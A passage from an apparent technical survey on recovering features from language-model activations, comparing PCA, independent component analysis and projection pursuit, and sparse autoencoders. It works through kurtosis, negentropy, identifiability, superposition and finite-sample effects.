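The columns of $FQ$ are a different set of directions with exactly the same covariance. PCA chooses a perpendicular set by convention rather than by inferring it from the data. *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) presents ICA as an extension of PCA because PCA can impose independence only up to second order and its directions are orthogonal.

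If the true directions aren't perpendicular, the convention gives wrong answers. Multiplying $\Sigma$ by $f_j$ leaves a contribution from every feature that isn't perpendicular to $f_j$, and these contributions can't cancel if the feature directions are linearly independent. PCA therefore returns a feature exactly only if it is perpendicular to all the others. In the earlier example of two features 53 degrees apart, PCA returned neither.

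PCA can still find the space the features occupy. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026) point out in their textbook, *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, that the error PCA minimises doesn't change when we rotate the components among themselves, so only their span matters. If 100 features lie in a 512-dimensional space with a little noise spread evenly in all directions, the top 100 components span very nearly the right subspace, even if no component lines up with a feature.

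### Two Laplace features

The smallest example in which shape succeeds and variance fails has two perpendicular features with independent Laplace strengths, each with variance 1. Projecting onto a direction at angle $\theta$ from the first feature gives

$$y = a_1 \cos\theta + a_2 \sin\theta$$

The projection's variance is $\cos^2\theta + \sin^2\theta = 1$ at every angle $\theta$. Its excess kurtosis is $3(\cos^4\theta + \sin^4\theta)$, which is 3 along either feature and falls to 1.5 halfway between them.

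Negentropy follows the same pattern. At 45 degrees, $y$ has density $\tfrac12(1 + 2|y|)e^{-2|y|}$, which has a rounded peak where the Laplace density has a sharp one and looks more like a bell curve. Its entropy is 1.395 nats (measured with natural logarithms), so its negentropy is about 0.024 nats, compared with 0.072 along either feature. A search on either index ends at one of the two features, with a positive or negative sign.

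### Ranking by variance and ranking by shape

When the variances do differ, PCA puts the features in order of variance, and that order can be close to the reverse of the order by kurtosis. Consider features that are either absent or present at one fixed strength. A feature present with probability $p$ at strength $s$ has

$$\text{variance} = p(1-p)\,s^2, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 6$$

The strength doesn't appear in the kurtosis at all. Now compare a rare, strong feature with a common, weak one.

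| Feature | Variance | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| On 0.1% of tokens, strength 5 | 0.025 | 995 |
| On half of tokens, strength 1 | 0.25 | −2 |

PCA ranks the common feature first because it has ten times the variance. Kurtosis ranks the rare feature first by a very large margin, whether we use its signed or absolute value. The common feature has an excess kurtosis of −2, which *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) shows is the lowest possible value. Only a variable with two equally likely values reaches it.

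Ranking directions by variance or kurtosis does not rank them by interpretability, since a person might find a rare feature as easy to describe as a common one. An analyst who keeps only the leading principal components will tend to discard rare features. Keeping only the directions with the highest kurtosis tends to discard common features instead.

By the formula, kurtosis is zero when $p(1-p) = 1/6$, which happens when the feature is present on about 21 percent of tokens. Kurtosis therefore can't distinguish this feature from a Gaussian, even though the feature takes only two values. Forré gives a symmetric example of the same problem with three values. The log cosh index does hardly better on the 21 percent feature, with a score of 0.00005, about a twenty-fifth of the Laplace score. The moment formula gives it 0.17 because the formula includes skewness and the feature is quite lopsided.

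### Why kurtosis peaks at the sources

The Laplace example generalises to any number of independent features at any angles to one another, provided their directions are linearly independent. In ICA terms, the strengths are the sources $s$, and $x = As$, where the columns of $A$ are the feature directions. We can centre the sources and absorb their scales into $A$ so that each source has variance 1.

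Whitening turns the data into $z = Qs$ for some matrix $Q$. Since $z$ and $s$ both have the identity as their covariance, $QQ^\top = I$, and $Q$ is orthogonal. Only a rotation (possibly with a reflection) remains to be found. The projection of $z$ onto a unit vector $w$ is

$$y = w^\top z = q^\top s, \qquad q = Q^\top w$$

where $q$ is also a unit vector. If $q$ has a single nonzero entry, the search has found a source.

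Start with two sources $X$ and $Y$ and weights with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$. Expanding the fourth power and dropping the terms that vanish because the means are zero, we get

$$E[(aX + bY)^4] = a^4 E[X^4] + 6a^2b^2 + b^4 E[Y^4]$$

To get the excess kurtosis we subtract 3, which we can write as $3(a^2+b^2)^2 = 3a^4 + 6a^2b^2 + 3b^4$. The cross terms cancel and leave $a^4\kappa(X) + b^4\kappa(Y)$. The same cancellation works for any number of sources:

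$$\kappa(y) = \sum_i q_i^4\, \kappa_i$$

Let $M$ be the largest $|\kappa_i|$, and suppose it isn't zero. Then

$$|\kappa(y)| \le M \sum_i q_i^4 \le M \Big(\sum_i q_i^2\Big)^2 = M$$

The second inequality is strict if two or more entries of $q$ are nonzero. The excess kurtosis therefore reaches its greatest magnitude only along a source. This proof is Forré's, and it assumes only that the sources are independent and have finite fourth moments.

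Hill-climbing can also stop at lower peaks, so we need to know where those are. For sparse features, all the $\kappa_i$ are positive. Let $u_i = q_i^2$. The $u_i$ are non-negative and add up to 1, so they range over a simplex (a triangle when there are three sources), and the index becomes $\sum_i \kappa_i u_i^2$. This function is strictly convex, so it can have local maxima only at the corners of the simplex, where one $u_i$ equals 1. Every corner is a local maximum, because moving a small amount $\delta$ of weight away from source $i$ lowers the index from $\kappa_i$ to roughly $(1 - 2\delta)\kappa_i$. The local maxima of the index are therefore exactly the source directions.

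*Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* (Ma, 2021) proves the version with equal weights by checking every point where the slope is zero. Each of these points is an equal mixture of $k$ sources, with an index $1/k$ times that of a single source, and only $k = 1$ gives a maximum. Buchanan and colleagues report the same optimization landscape for a standard model of sparse features, in which a feature is absent with probability $1-\theta$ and otherwise has a Gaussian strength. Such a feature has excess kurtosis $3(1-\theta)/\theta$, which is 297 if it is present on 1 percent of inputs.

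The peaks are tall but narrow. In 512 dimensions, the average of $\sum_i q_i^4$ over random directions is 3/514. If each source has an excess kurtosis of 95, as a fixed-strength feature present on 1 percent of inputs does, the excess kurtosis along a random direction averages only about 0.55. The proof still holds, because it assumes exact averages over unlimited data, but a search usually starts from a direction along which the projected data are hard to tell from a Gaussian.

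### The entropy version

The corresponding result for entropy rests on the *entropy power inequality*, which says that for independent continuous variables $v_i$,

$$e^{2H(\sum_i v_i)} \ge \sum_i e^{2H(v_i)}$$

An appendix to *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* carries the argument from there. Put $v_i = q_i s_i$. Multiplying a variable by $q_i$ adds $\ln|q_i|$ to its entropy, so the right-hand side becomes $\sum_i q_i^2 e^{2H(s_i)}$. The weights $q_i^2$ add up to 1 and the logarithm is concave, so taking logarithms gives

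$$H(y) \ge \sum_i q_i^2 H(s_i)$$

All these variables have variance 1, so we can subtract both sides from the entropy of a Gaussian. With $J$ for negentropy,

$$J(y) \le \sum_i q_i^2 J(s_i)$$

A mixture therefore can't have a higher negentropy than the most non-Gaussian source in it. This bound is quite loose. For the two Laplace features at 45 degrees, it is 0.072 nats, while the true negentropy is 0.024 nats.

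The bound is more useful when summed over a full set of $d$ perpendicular directions in whitened space. Each source's weights $q_i^2$ then sum to 1 across the set, so the total negentropy is at most $\sum_i J(s_i)$, and the source directions reach this maximum. This supports searching for all the directions together, as symmetric FastICA does.

The inequality locates the best answer but, unlike the kurtosis result, doesn't rule out false local peaks, so a search on true negentropy could still get stuck.

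### Comon's identifiability theorem

Both arguments concern particular indices. A more basic question is whether some other set of independent sources, along other directions, could have produced exactly the same data. If so, no index could pick out the right set. Comon's theorem says that this can't happen under three conditions:

- The sources are mutually independent, and none of them is constant.
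- At most one source is Gaussian.
- There are no more sources than dimensions, and their directions are linearly independent.

Under these conditions, the data determine the feature directions except for their order, sign and length. No method can remove these ambiguities. For example, doubling a direction's length and halving the feature's strength leaves the data unchanged.

*Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) traces the result to the Darmois–Skitovich theorem from the 1950s. By this theorem, if two weighted sums of the same independent variables are independent of each other, then any variable with a nonzero weight in both sums must be Gaussian.

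Let $y = Cs$ be another set of independent sources, with $C$ invertible. By Darmois–Skitovich, each non-Gaussian source appears in only one of the $y_i$. If the one Gaussian source appeared in two of them, it would be the only source they shared, so they would be correlated, contradicting their independence. So every source appears in exactly one $y_i$, and because $C$ is invertible, each $y_i$ contains exactly one source. The $y_i$ are therefore the original sources, reordered and rescaled.

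The argument fails when two sources are Gaussian, because the correlations they cause can cancel. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are independent Gaussians with equal variance, then $s_1 + s_2$ and $s_1 - s_2$ are also independent, so we cannot tell from the data which pair is the original. PCA has the same rotation ambiguity for every set of equal-variance features. Here, the non-Gaussian sources remain identifiable.

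Forré stresses that the theorem requires non-Gaussian sources, not nonzero kurtosis. The feature present on 21 percent of tokens is therefore identifiable, even though kurtosis has no peak in its direction. If it is the only feature with zero kurtosis, full FastICA can still find it by elimination, as the one direction perpendicular to all the others.

Forré also proves a version for data with added Gaussian noise of any covariance. It additionally requires that no source contains an independent Gaussian part. Features that are exactly zero on some inputs meet this condition, because adding an independent Gaussian would remove the exact zeros. According to De Lathauwer and colleagues, Gaussian noise adds nothing to fourth-order cumulants (the unstandardised form of excess kurtosis), but it changes the covariance used for whitening. If there are fewer sources than dimensions, they estimate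 the noise from the leftover dimensions and subtract it, which isn't possible when there are as many sources as dimensions.

The first concern for neural networks is the independence condition. Features for Korean text and Korean surnames, for example, will tend to be active together, so neither the theorem nor the kurtosis proof covers them. Even when its conditions hold, the theorem shows only that the independent sources that generated the activations can be recovered. Whether people could label those sources is a separate hypothesis. The limit on the number of sources is also a problem if networks use superposition.

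### Features that are exactly zero

Sparse features cause a problem for an entropy index, because a feature that is exactly zero on most inputs has infinite negentropy. Differential entropy is defined through a density, and such a feature doesn't have one because it has a lump of probability at zero. If we spread a lump of probability $m$ over a small width $h$, it contributes roughly $m \ln h$ to the entropy, which goes to minus infinity as $h$ shrinks to zero.

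Independent features are sometimes all absent at once. With 512 features, each present on 1 percent of inputs, this happens on $0.99^{512}$, or about 0.6 percent, of inputs. The activation is the same vector on all of those inputs, so its projection onto any given direction is also the same. Every direction, not only the feature directions, therefore has a lump (a single value with positive probability) and infinite negentropy. Taken literally, the index can't rank directions, and the entropy proof no longer applies because its variables aren't continuous.

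Adding a little Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\varepsilon$ in every whitened direction, fixes this by making all the entropies finite. If the features' strengths vary continuously whenever they are present, the entropies behave like $m \ln \varepsilon$ for small $\varepsilon$, where $m$ is 0.99 along a feature direction and about 0.006 along a direction that mixes all 512 features. The feature directions therefore have by far the lowest entropy, as we wanted.

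However, the scores now depend on the noise. With a kernel density estimate, they depend on the kernel width in the same way, and halving that width adds almost 0.7 nats to the score of a feature that is absent 99 percent of the time. A program can therefore report an ordinary-looking negentropy that mostly reflects the chosen width.

The amount of noise added to the original activations, before whitening, can change which feature ranks first. For the rare and common features in the table, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives the common feature a negentropy of 0.94 nats and the rare one 0.62, so exact entropy ranks them in the same order as PCA. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the scores are 0.01 and 0.04, and the rare feature ranks first.

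Kurtosis and the log cosh index avoid this problem because they are averages of ordinary functions, which stay finite however many values are exactly zero. They also rank the features differently from true negentropy. At the lower noise level, the log cosh index gives the rare feature 0.049 and the common one 0.003, while true negentropy ranks the common one higher. *On the Estimation of Entropy in the FastICA Algorithm* (2018) warns that the quantity FastICA maximises may be very different from the negentropy it is meant to approximate. In this case, the difference helps someone looking for rare features.

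## Theory when features outnumber dimensions

The proofs for independent features relied on whitening to make the feature directions perpendicular, so that a projection could contain only one feature. When there are more features than dimensions, whitening can't make them all perpendicular. Projecting onto one feature's direction then mixes in other features, which makes the projected values look more Gaussian.

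### How superposition dilutes the signal

Suppose $n$ features have independent strengths, each with variance 1 and excess kurtosis $K$, and their directions are random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions. The projection onto a unit vector $w$ is $y = \sum_i c_i a_i$, where $c_i = f_i^\top w$. The same cancellation as before gives the fourth-order part, but the $c_i^2$ no longer add up to 1, so we have to divide by the squared variance:

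$$\kappa(y) = K\,\frac{\sum_i c_i^4}{\left(\sum_i c_i^2\right)^2}$$

For a random direction, $c_i^2$ averages $1/d$ and $c_i^4$ averages about $3/d^2$. If $w$ is itself a feature direction, that feature has a coefficient of 1 and the others behave like random directions. Therefore

$$\kappa_{\text{feature}} \approx K\,\frac{1 + 3n/d^2}{(1 + n/d)^2}, \qquad \kappa_{\text{random}} \approx \frac{3K}{n}$$

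The denominator on the left does most of the damage. The feature supplies a variance of 1 and the others together supply $n/d$.

An example model has 768 dimensions, a common width for small language models, and 6,144 features, eight times as many. Each feature is absent on most inputs, and its strength on the rest follows a Gaussian distribution.

| Inputs with a given feature | Features present per input | $K$ | Excess kurtosis along a feature | Along a random direction |
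|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6 | 2,997 | 38 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 61 | 297 | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 614 | 27 | 0.34 | 0.013 |

Superposition cuts the excess kurtosis along a feature by a factor of nearly 80. When features are active 0.1 percent of the time, this hardly matters, because 38 is still far above the excess kurtosis along any random direction. At 10 percent, the excess kurtosis along a feature is only 0.34, which is much closer to a Gaussian's 0 than to a Laplace variable's 3. In every row, the value along a feature is about 26 times the value along a random direction, so with unlimited data the features stand out equally well at any sparsity. With limited data, the difference at 10 percent, between 0.34 and 0.013, is much harder to detect.

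The ratio depends on the number of features $n$. When $n$ is much larger than the dimension $d$, the ratio is roughly $1 + d^2/(3n)$, which falls to 2 at about 197,000 features in 768 dimensions.

Choosing a better direction than the feature's own helps only a little. Let $g_i = \Sigma^{-1/2} f_i$ be the feature vectors after whitening. The whitened data have identity covariance, so $\sum_i g_i g_i^\top = I$, and taking the trace gives $\sum_i \|g_i\|^2 = d$. The largest share of any projection's variance that feature $i$ can supply is $\|g_i\|^2$. This maximum therefore averages $d/n$ over the features, one eighth here, however the network arranges its directions. The projection that reaches this share has an excess kurtosis of about 48 in the first row of the table and 0.43 in the last, compared with 38 and 0.34 along the feature direction.

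In this example, variance barely distinguishes feature directions from others, averaging 9 along a feature direction and 8 along a random one. Chance alignments among the randomly drawn feature directions have a larger effect. Random matrix theory predicts that they will make the components' variances range from about 3.3 to 14.7. The first component points in a direction with which unusually many features partly align, and it need not be close to any one of them.

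### Rare features lose their advantage

The calculation gave every feature the same variance, so a feature present on 0.1 percent of inputs had to be ten times as strong when present as one on 10 percent. That assumption favours rare features a great deal. If a feature has variance $\sigma^2$ and the others contribute a variance of $B$ along its direction, its own contribution to the excess kurtosis is

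$$\frac{K\sigma^4}{(\sigma^2 + B)^2}$$

Now let every feature, whatever its frequency $\theta$, have a Gaussian strength with variance 1 when present. Then $\sigma^2 = \theta$ and $K\sigma^4 \approx 3\theta$. When $B$ is much larger than $\theta$, the excess kurtosis is about $3\theta/B^2$, which increases with frequency.

For example, suppose half of the 6,144 features are present on 1 percent of inputs and half on 0.1 percent. The excess kurtosis is about 10 along the more common features, 1.7 along the rarer ones and 0.26 along a random direction. Without superposition, it would be 297 along the more common features and 2,997 along the rarer ones. So superposition can reverse which group has the higher kurtosis, and a search for high kurtosis is then somewhat biased, like PCA, toward features that carry more variance.

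### Where the searches stop

Hill-climbing may not end at a feature direction, even if the index is high there. The search could stop at another local maximum, in a direction that mixes many features. Two papers address this problem for the fourth-order sum in the numerator above, which determines how directions rank whenever the variance is the same in all of them.

Ge and Ma (2017), in *On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions*, draw $n$ vectors $v_i$ at random from a standard Gaussian in $d$ dimensions, so each has a length of about $\sqrt d$, and study

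$$f(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (v_i^\top w)^4, \qquad \|w\| = 1$$

The main theorem assumes that $d$ is large and that $n$ lies between $d^{1+\varepsilon}$ and $d^{2-\varepsilon}$ for some small constant $\varepsilon$. The average of $f$ over random starting points is $3n$. With high probability, $f$ has exactly $2n$ local maxima among the points where it exceeds this average by any fixed percentage, one close to each feature direction and one close to its negative. In the worked example, $f$ is about 18,000 at a typical random start and about 600,000 at a feature.

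The theorem's weakness is that it covers only points whose objective value is slightly above average, while a random starting point is about average. Ge and Ma conjecture that a fixed number of uphill steps is enough to reach the region the theorem covers, but they don't prove it. The gap is larger than "slightly" suggests. Qu, Zhai and colleagues (2019) point out in *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning* that the region above the threshold shrinks geometrically as a fraction of the sphere as the dimension grows.

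Qu and colleagues remove the condition on the start and pay for it elsewhere. They maximise the average fourth power of the projected data over all unit vectors, under these assumptions:

- The feature directions form a *unit-norm tight frame*, which means that they all have length 1 and that equal-variance features give the data the same variance in every direction.
- No two directions have an inner product above $\mu$ in absolute value, with $\mu$ below 1/40.
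- Each feature is independently present with probability $\theta$, below one third, and has a Gaussian strength when present.
- There are at most about three times as many features as dimensions.

Given enough data, every local maximum on the whole sphere is then close to a feature direction or its negative. At every other stationary point, the objective increases in some direction, so a suitable search from a random start will end near one of these feature directions or its negative.

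These conditions are too strict to allow even twice as many features as dimensions at a width of 768, let alone the eightfold excess in the example. The Welch bound, a lower limit on the largest overlap in an overcomplete set, implies that any set of 1,536 or more directions in 768 dimensions contains a pair with an inner product of at least 0.0255, which is above 1/40.

Their simulations were more encouraging than their theorem: with random starts and an exact objective (no sampling error), searches kept finding features until the number of features reached roughly the square of the dimension. They counted a direction as found if its cosine with a true one was above 0.95, which means the two were within about 18 degrees. So the practical limit looks similar to the one in Ge and Ma's theorem, and 6,144 features in 768 dimensions would be far below it.

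Both results use the fourth power, so they don't directly cover the log cosh index in FastICA. They also assume that the features are equally weighted and not too close together. *Landscape analysis of an improved power method for tensor decomposition* (Kileel, Klock and Pereira, 2021) shows that when two features in a plane are less than 90 degrees apart, the maxima of the fourth-order sum shift away from the features and towards each other. At 60 degrees or less, they merge into a single maximum halfway between the features.

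If those two were the only features, whitening would solve the problem by making them perpendicular. With 6,144 features in 768 dimensions, however, whitening widens a 50-degree angle to only about 54 degrees, because the transformation also depends on all the other features. Projection pursuit may then find a single direction that blends two closely related features.

### When the index is flat

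The three features in two dimensions that served as the first example of superposition turn out to be a bad case for kurtosis. Their directions are 120 degrees apart. For a projection at angle $\phi$ from the first one,

$$\sum_i c_i^2 = \frac32, \qquad \sum_i c_i^4 = \frac98$$

at every $\phi$. The excess kurtosis is $K/2$ in all directions, so the index has no peaks at all, though the data are clearly non-Gaussian.

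In *Identifiable but Hard to Estimate*, Xiao, Fang and colleagues (2026) study this geometry for any number of equally spaced features in a plane. The full distribution still determines the directions, but as features are added, identifying them requires higher and higher moments. For ten features, they calculate that any method, even one that already knows everything except the orientation, would need at least about 60 million observations to find the orientation to within 4.5 degrees three times out of four.

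When feature strengths are skewed rather than symmetric, as with SAE features, which are never negative, skewness can also help identify the feature directions. For the triangle of three features, the third-order sum is $\sum_i c_i^3 = \tfrac34\cos 3\phi$, which peaks exactly at the three feature directions. If each feature is present on 5 percent of inputs at a fixed strength, the skewness is about 1.7 along a feature and zero 30 degrees away from it. Jones and Sibson's moment index includes squared skewness, so maximizing it would find all three features, which kurtosis alone cannot do.

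### Listing all the features

The assumption that an orthogonal set of directions can include one for every feature clearly fails when features outnumber dimensions. In the example, FastICA's constraint lets it find at most an eighth of the features, even if the index has a peak at each one.

The returned directions are also less accurate. Pairs of random features are nearly perpendicular, but a large group of them is far from orthogonal. Suppose the one-at-a-time version of FastICA has already found 384 directions. Each new direction must be perpendicular to all of them, but on average half the squared length of any further feature lies in the space they span. The closest allowed direction is therefore about 45 degrees from the feature, and there the feature contributes a quarter of its full value to the fourth-order sum.

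The symmetric version of FastICA spreads the error across all the directions. For 768 features picked at random, the best-fitting orthogonal set would have an average cosine of about 0.85 with them, which is an error of about 32 degrees. For 77 features, the error would be only about 9 degrees. So FastICA could represent a small number of features in superposition quite well, but it also has to return the rest of its directions, and those may not correspond to anything.

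One option is to drop the constraint and run many separate searches. Qu and colleagues tried this in 64 dimensions and recovered all $n$ features with a number of runs proportional to $n \ln n$. The number of random draws needed to collect a full set of $n$ coupons grows at the same rate. If every search is equally likely to end at any feature, finding all of 6,144 features would take about 57,000 searches. Real features differ in frequency and strength, so searches would probably find some of them repeatedly and others almost never.

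*Overcomplete ICA*, the other reply, keeps the ICA model but allows more sources than dimensions. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* sets out when the directions are unique in principle. If no source is Gaussian, they are unique as long as no two lie on the same line, however many sources there are. If one source is Gaussian, almost all sets of directions are still identifiable up to $d(d-1)/2$ sources, or 294,528 in 768 dimensions. Beyond that limit, only the Gaussian source's direction can be ambiguous. In two dimensions, for example, the sources could be an exponential along (1, 0), an exponential with added Gaussian noise along (0, 1), and a Gaussian along (1, 1). A Gaussian source along (1, 2) can produce data with the same distribution if the noise is added to the first source instead of the second.

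Practical algorithms work from a table of fourth-order joint moments, minus the part that a Gaussian would produce. Under the model, this table is a weighted sum of one simple term per feature. Kileel and Pereira (2019), in *Subspace Power Method for Symmetric Tensor Decomposition and Generalized PCA*, extract the space that these terms span, search it for a term that comes from a single direction, subtract that term and repeat. Ge and Ma mention the same strategy of removing one term at a time. The limit here is also $d(d-1)/2$ features.

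Each feature is exactly a global maximum of the modified objective, even when the features overlap. The objective always equals 1 at these maxima, so a search can recognise a false peak by its low score. But in 768 dimensions the table has about 14.6 billion distinct entries, all of which have to be estimated from data.

Finding a feature's direction doesn't recover its strength on a given input. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* notes that no linear map can undo the mixing once there are more sources than dimensions. In the worked example, the other features add noise with a standard deviation of about 2.8 to each projection. A feature present on 0.1 percent of inputs has a typical strength of 32, so it is easy to distinguish from the noise. One present on 10 percent of inputs has a typical strength of 3.2, and many of the inputs with the highest projections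 won't contain it. A person labelling that direction from its top examples would find it hard to tell what the feature is, even if the direction were exactly right.

### Correlated features

The analysis so far assumes that features are independent, but features in a language model are not. How much this matters depends on the type of dependence. Suppose two perpendicular features are each present on 1 percent of inputs, with independent Gaussian strengths centered on zero. If $r$ is the chance that one is present given that the other is, and the variances are scaled to 1, then the average fourth power of the projection is 300 along either feature and $150(1 + r)$ halfway between them. The peaks stay on the features but become less pronounced as $r$ rises, disappearing only when the two features always occur together.

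This works because knowing one strength doesn't change the expected value of the other, even though it changes the chance that the other is present. Statisticians call this *mean independence*. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, prove that pairwise mean independence is the weakest such condition under which the directions remain identifiable. Features with only positive strengths violate this condition if they tend to occur together, as Korean text and Korean surnames do, because the presence of one raises the expected strength of the other.

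Correlation between features also changes where a network puts them. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders on data recording which of 10,000 common words appeared in each chunk of Wikipedia text, with the words serving as known features. When the autoencoders had few dimensions, or when training penalised large weights, words with related meanings clustered instead of spreading out. Overlap between related words can help, because seeing "December" is evidence for "Christmas".

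The dilution formula assumes random directions, so it is too optimistic for features inside such a cluster. Each neighbour contributes more than $1/d$ of its variance, and some may be close enough for the peaks to merge. The correlations are useful for PCA. When Prieto and colleagues applied PCA to only the 12 columns of their data for month names, the first two components arranged the months in a circle in calendar order. The directions an autoencoder had learned for the months formed a similar circle. PCA recovered how the months relate to one another, though neither component corresponds to a month.

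### Features that fill a plane

Circles like this one also appear in real language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a multi-dimensional feature as *irreducible* if no rotation and shift can split it into two independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They searched for such features in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping SAE directions that point in similar ways and plotting the activations that each group reconstructs. The days of the week and the months formed circles in both models, and the years of the twentieth century formed one in GPT-2. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B suggest these models use the circles to compute sums such as "two days after Monday".

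A search for a single direction cannot return a circle. A point spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 has a projection of $\cos\phi$, with variance ½ and an average fourth power of ⅜. Its excess kurtosis is

$$\frac{3/8}{(1/2)^2} - 3 = -1.5$$

whichever direction in the plane we choose. Seven equally common and equally spaced days give exactly the same number.

However, the circle appears only when the text mentions a day. If a fraction $q$ of inputs do so and activations in the plane are otherwise zero, the excess kurtosis becomes $1.5/q - 3$, or 147 for 1 percent of inputs. Projection pursuit might well find the plane, but no direction within it would score higher than the others. The search would stop at an arbitrary one, and someone reading its top examples might label it "Monday and Tuesday" without noticing that the feature is a cycle.

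In the models, the shape is closer to a cone than a circle, because the first principal component of each group mostly measures how strongly the feature is active. The circle appears in the second and third components. The natural fix for projection pursuit would be to search for planes instead of lines, as Jones and Sibson did in their beetle data. Kileel and Pereira's method also has a version for features that fill subspaces.

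### Two sets of features in one space

A thought experiment from debates about SAEs raises a more basic problem. In it, a language model has a thousand features for different animals, all in a 50-dimensional subspace of its activations. Fifty attribute directions, such as size, furriness and tail length, span the same subspace, so the vector for an elephant is also a combination of attributes. Some parts of the model read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants. Others read the attribute directions, for example to work out whether a furry animal might trigger someone's allergies.

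An activation in this subspace equals the weighted sum of its animal features, and it also equals the weighted sum of its attribute features. Adding the two sums together would give twice the activation, so here no single list of features both adds up to the activation and contains every variable the model uses. A dictionary of animals makes the allergy computation look like a thousand small connections, and a dictionary of attributes makes the facts about elephants look that way too.

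A direction can play a role in the model's computation even if it can't vary freely. If some part of the network reads the elephant direction, a description that leaves it out will be hard to follow. This is a reply to the objection that the attributes are the real units because only they can vary freely. If an elephant is nothing more than its attributes, the model has no separate way to represent a small, furry elephant as an elephant.

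The two methods could each find interpretable directions here but miss the ones the other finds. Suppose only one animal is present at a time, 1 percent of inputs contain an animal, and the animals' vectors are spread evenly through the subspace. The excess kurtosis is then about 490 along an animal direction and 290 along an attribute direction, so projection pursuit favors the animal directions. If the attributes are perpendicular, uncorrelated across animals and different in variance, PCA will return the attribute directions.

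Claims about feature superposition usually concern a single layer, which may be too narrow. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that if a feature spans several layers, a dictionary for any one layer captures only part of it. Some evidence is consistent with such features but doesn't establish that they exist.

### Sparse autoencoders on synthetic features

SAEs can have as many directions as there are features, so FastICA's limit on the number of directions doesn't apply to them. They still often fail to find the right directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. They trained four types of SAE, each with 3,200 directions and the correct number of active features.

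In the first setting, every feature was present on 0.625 percent of inputs. Three of the four types accounted for about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, had a matching direction (cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9 percent of them, which shows that the data contained enough information to find nearly every feature at 32 features per dimension. TopK keeps a fixed number of directions active on every input, and Korznikov and colleagues suggest that this strict limit leaves less room for wrong solutions.

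The second setting was more realistic, with features appearing in anywhere from about 3 inputs in a million to 6 in a hundred. Recovery fell to 43 percent for TopK and was 7 to 9 percent for the others, though all four accounted for 71 percent of the variance. Almost all the features they found were among the most common.

Korznikov and colleagues didn't test projection pursuit, but the dilution formula gives a rough estimate of how well a kurtosis search would work. In the first setting, the excess kurtosis along a feature is a little under twice that along a random direction, compared with 26 times in the 768-dimensional example. In the second, it is about six times the random value for the most common features, but less than 10 percent above it for a feature of median frequency. A kurtosis search would therefore probably miss most of the rare features too.

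Independent random features are also the easy case. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that SAEs blend correlated features when training allows too few active directions, even if the true directions are perpendicular. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some of the features are correlated, and many can occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". They estimate that these features are about as crowded as a billion features would be in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. None of the five types of SAE they trained recovered the features perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs found the best directions but were among the poorer ones at reconstructing the activations.

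## Theory and simulation of limited samples

The proofs so far used exact averages, as if data were unlimited. Researchers have to estimate every index value from a finite sample, and a search favours directions where the estimate happens to be too high. From here on, $n$ is the number of activations in the sample, not the number of features, and $d$ is still the number of dimensions.

High-dimensional data look Gaussian when projected onto almost any direction, even if the data have plenty of structure. A search can still find strongly non-Gaussian directions, even in data with no structure, because it selects the most unusual directions rather than typical ones.

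### Typical directions

The first result is Diaconis and Freedman's 1984 theorem. *Approximation of Projections of Random Vectors* (Meckes, 2009) states it for a fixed set of data points projected onto a random direction. If nearly all the points have nearly the same length and nearly all pairs of points are nearly perpendicular, the distribution of the projected points approaches a Gaussian as the number of points $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow, with a probability that approaches 1.

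The projection of one fixed point $x$ onto a random direction is close to a Gaussian draw with variance $\|x\|^2/d$. Points of equal length give draws with equal variance, and nearly perpendicular points give nearly independent draws. When both conditions hold, a histogram of the draws is close to a Gaussian, whatever clusters or sparse features the points contain.

Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, prove that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If the lengths vary, a typical projection looks like a mixture of Gaussians with different variances. Write $v = \|x\|^2/d$. The excess kurtosis of the mixture is

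$$\kappa = \frac{3\,\mathrm{Var}(v)}{E[v]^2}$$

If the squared length has a standard deviation of half its mean, for example, a typical direction has an excess kurtosis of 0.75. Variation in length also explains why random directions in the 768-dimensional superposition example had an excess kurtosis of 1.5 when only about six features were present per input, since activations with so few features vary a lot in length. Positive excess kurtosis alone is therefore not enough to show that a direction is special.

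Meckes gives explicit bounds on the distance between a random projection and a Gaussian, but they are too loose to help at the width of a small language model. For whitened data in 768 dimensions, they rule out only distances above about 0.8 at best. A projection that put every point at zero would be only 0.78 from a Gaussian on the same scale.

*Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) points out that bounds of this kind give a lower limit on how many random directions one should expect to try before finding a non-Gaussian one. In 768 dimensions, the chance that a random direction lies within 60 degrees of a given line is less than 1 in $10^{48}$. Any practical method therefore has to optimize the index, which means searching for the atypical directions that the theorem doesn't cover.

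### Non-Gaussian directions in pure noise

Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018), in *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, studied what such a search could find in $n$ independent draws from a $d$-dimensional standard Gaussian, where every direction fixed in advance has a true excess kurtosis of zero. What the search can find depends on the ratio $\gamma = d/n$.

When there are more dimensions than data points, we can construct a misleading direction by solving linear equations. Zhang, Ye and Wang (2023), in *A Computational Perspective on Projection Pursuit in High Dimensions*, set out the steps. Choose any list of target values $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and look for a vector $w$ with

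$$w^\top x_i = a_i \quad \text{for every } i$$

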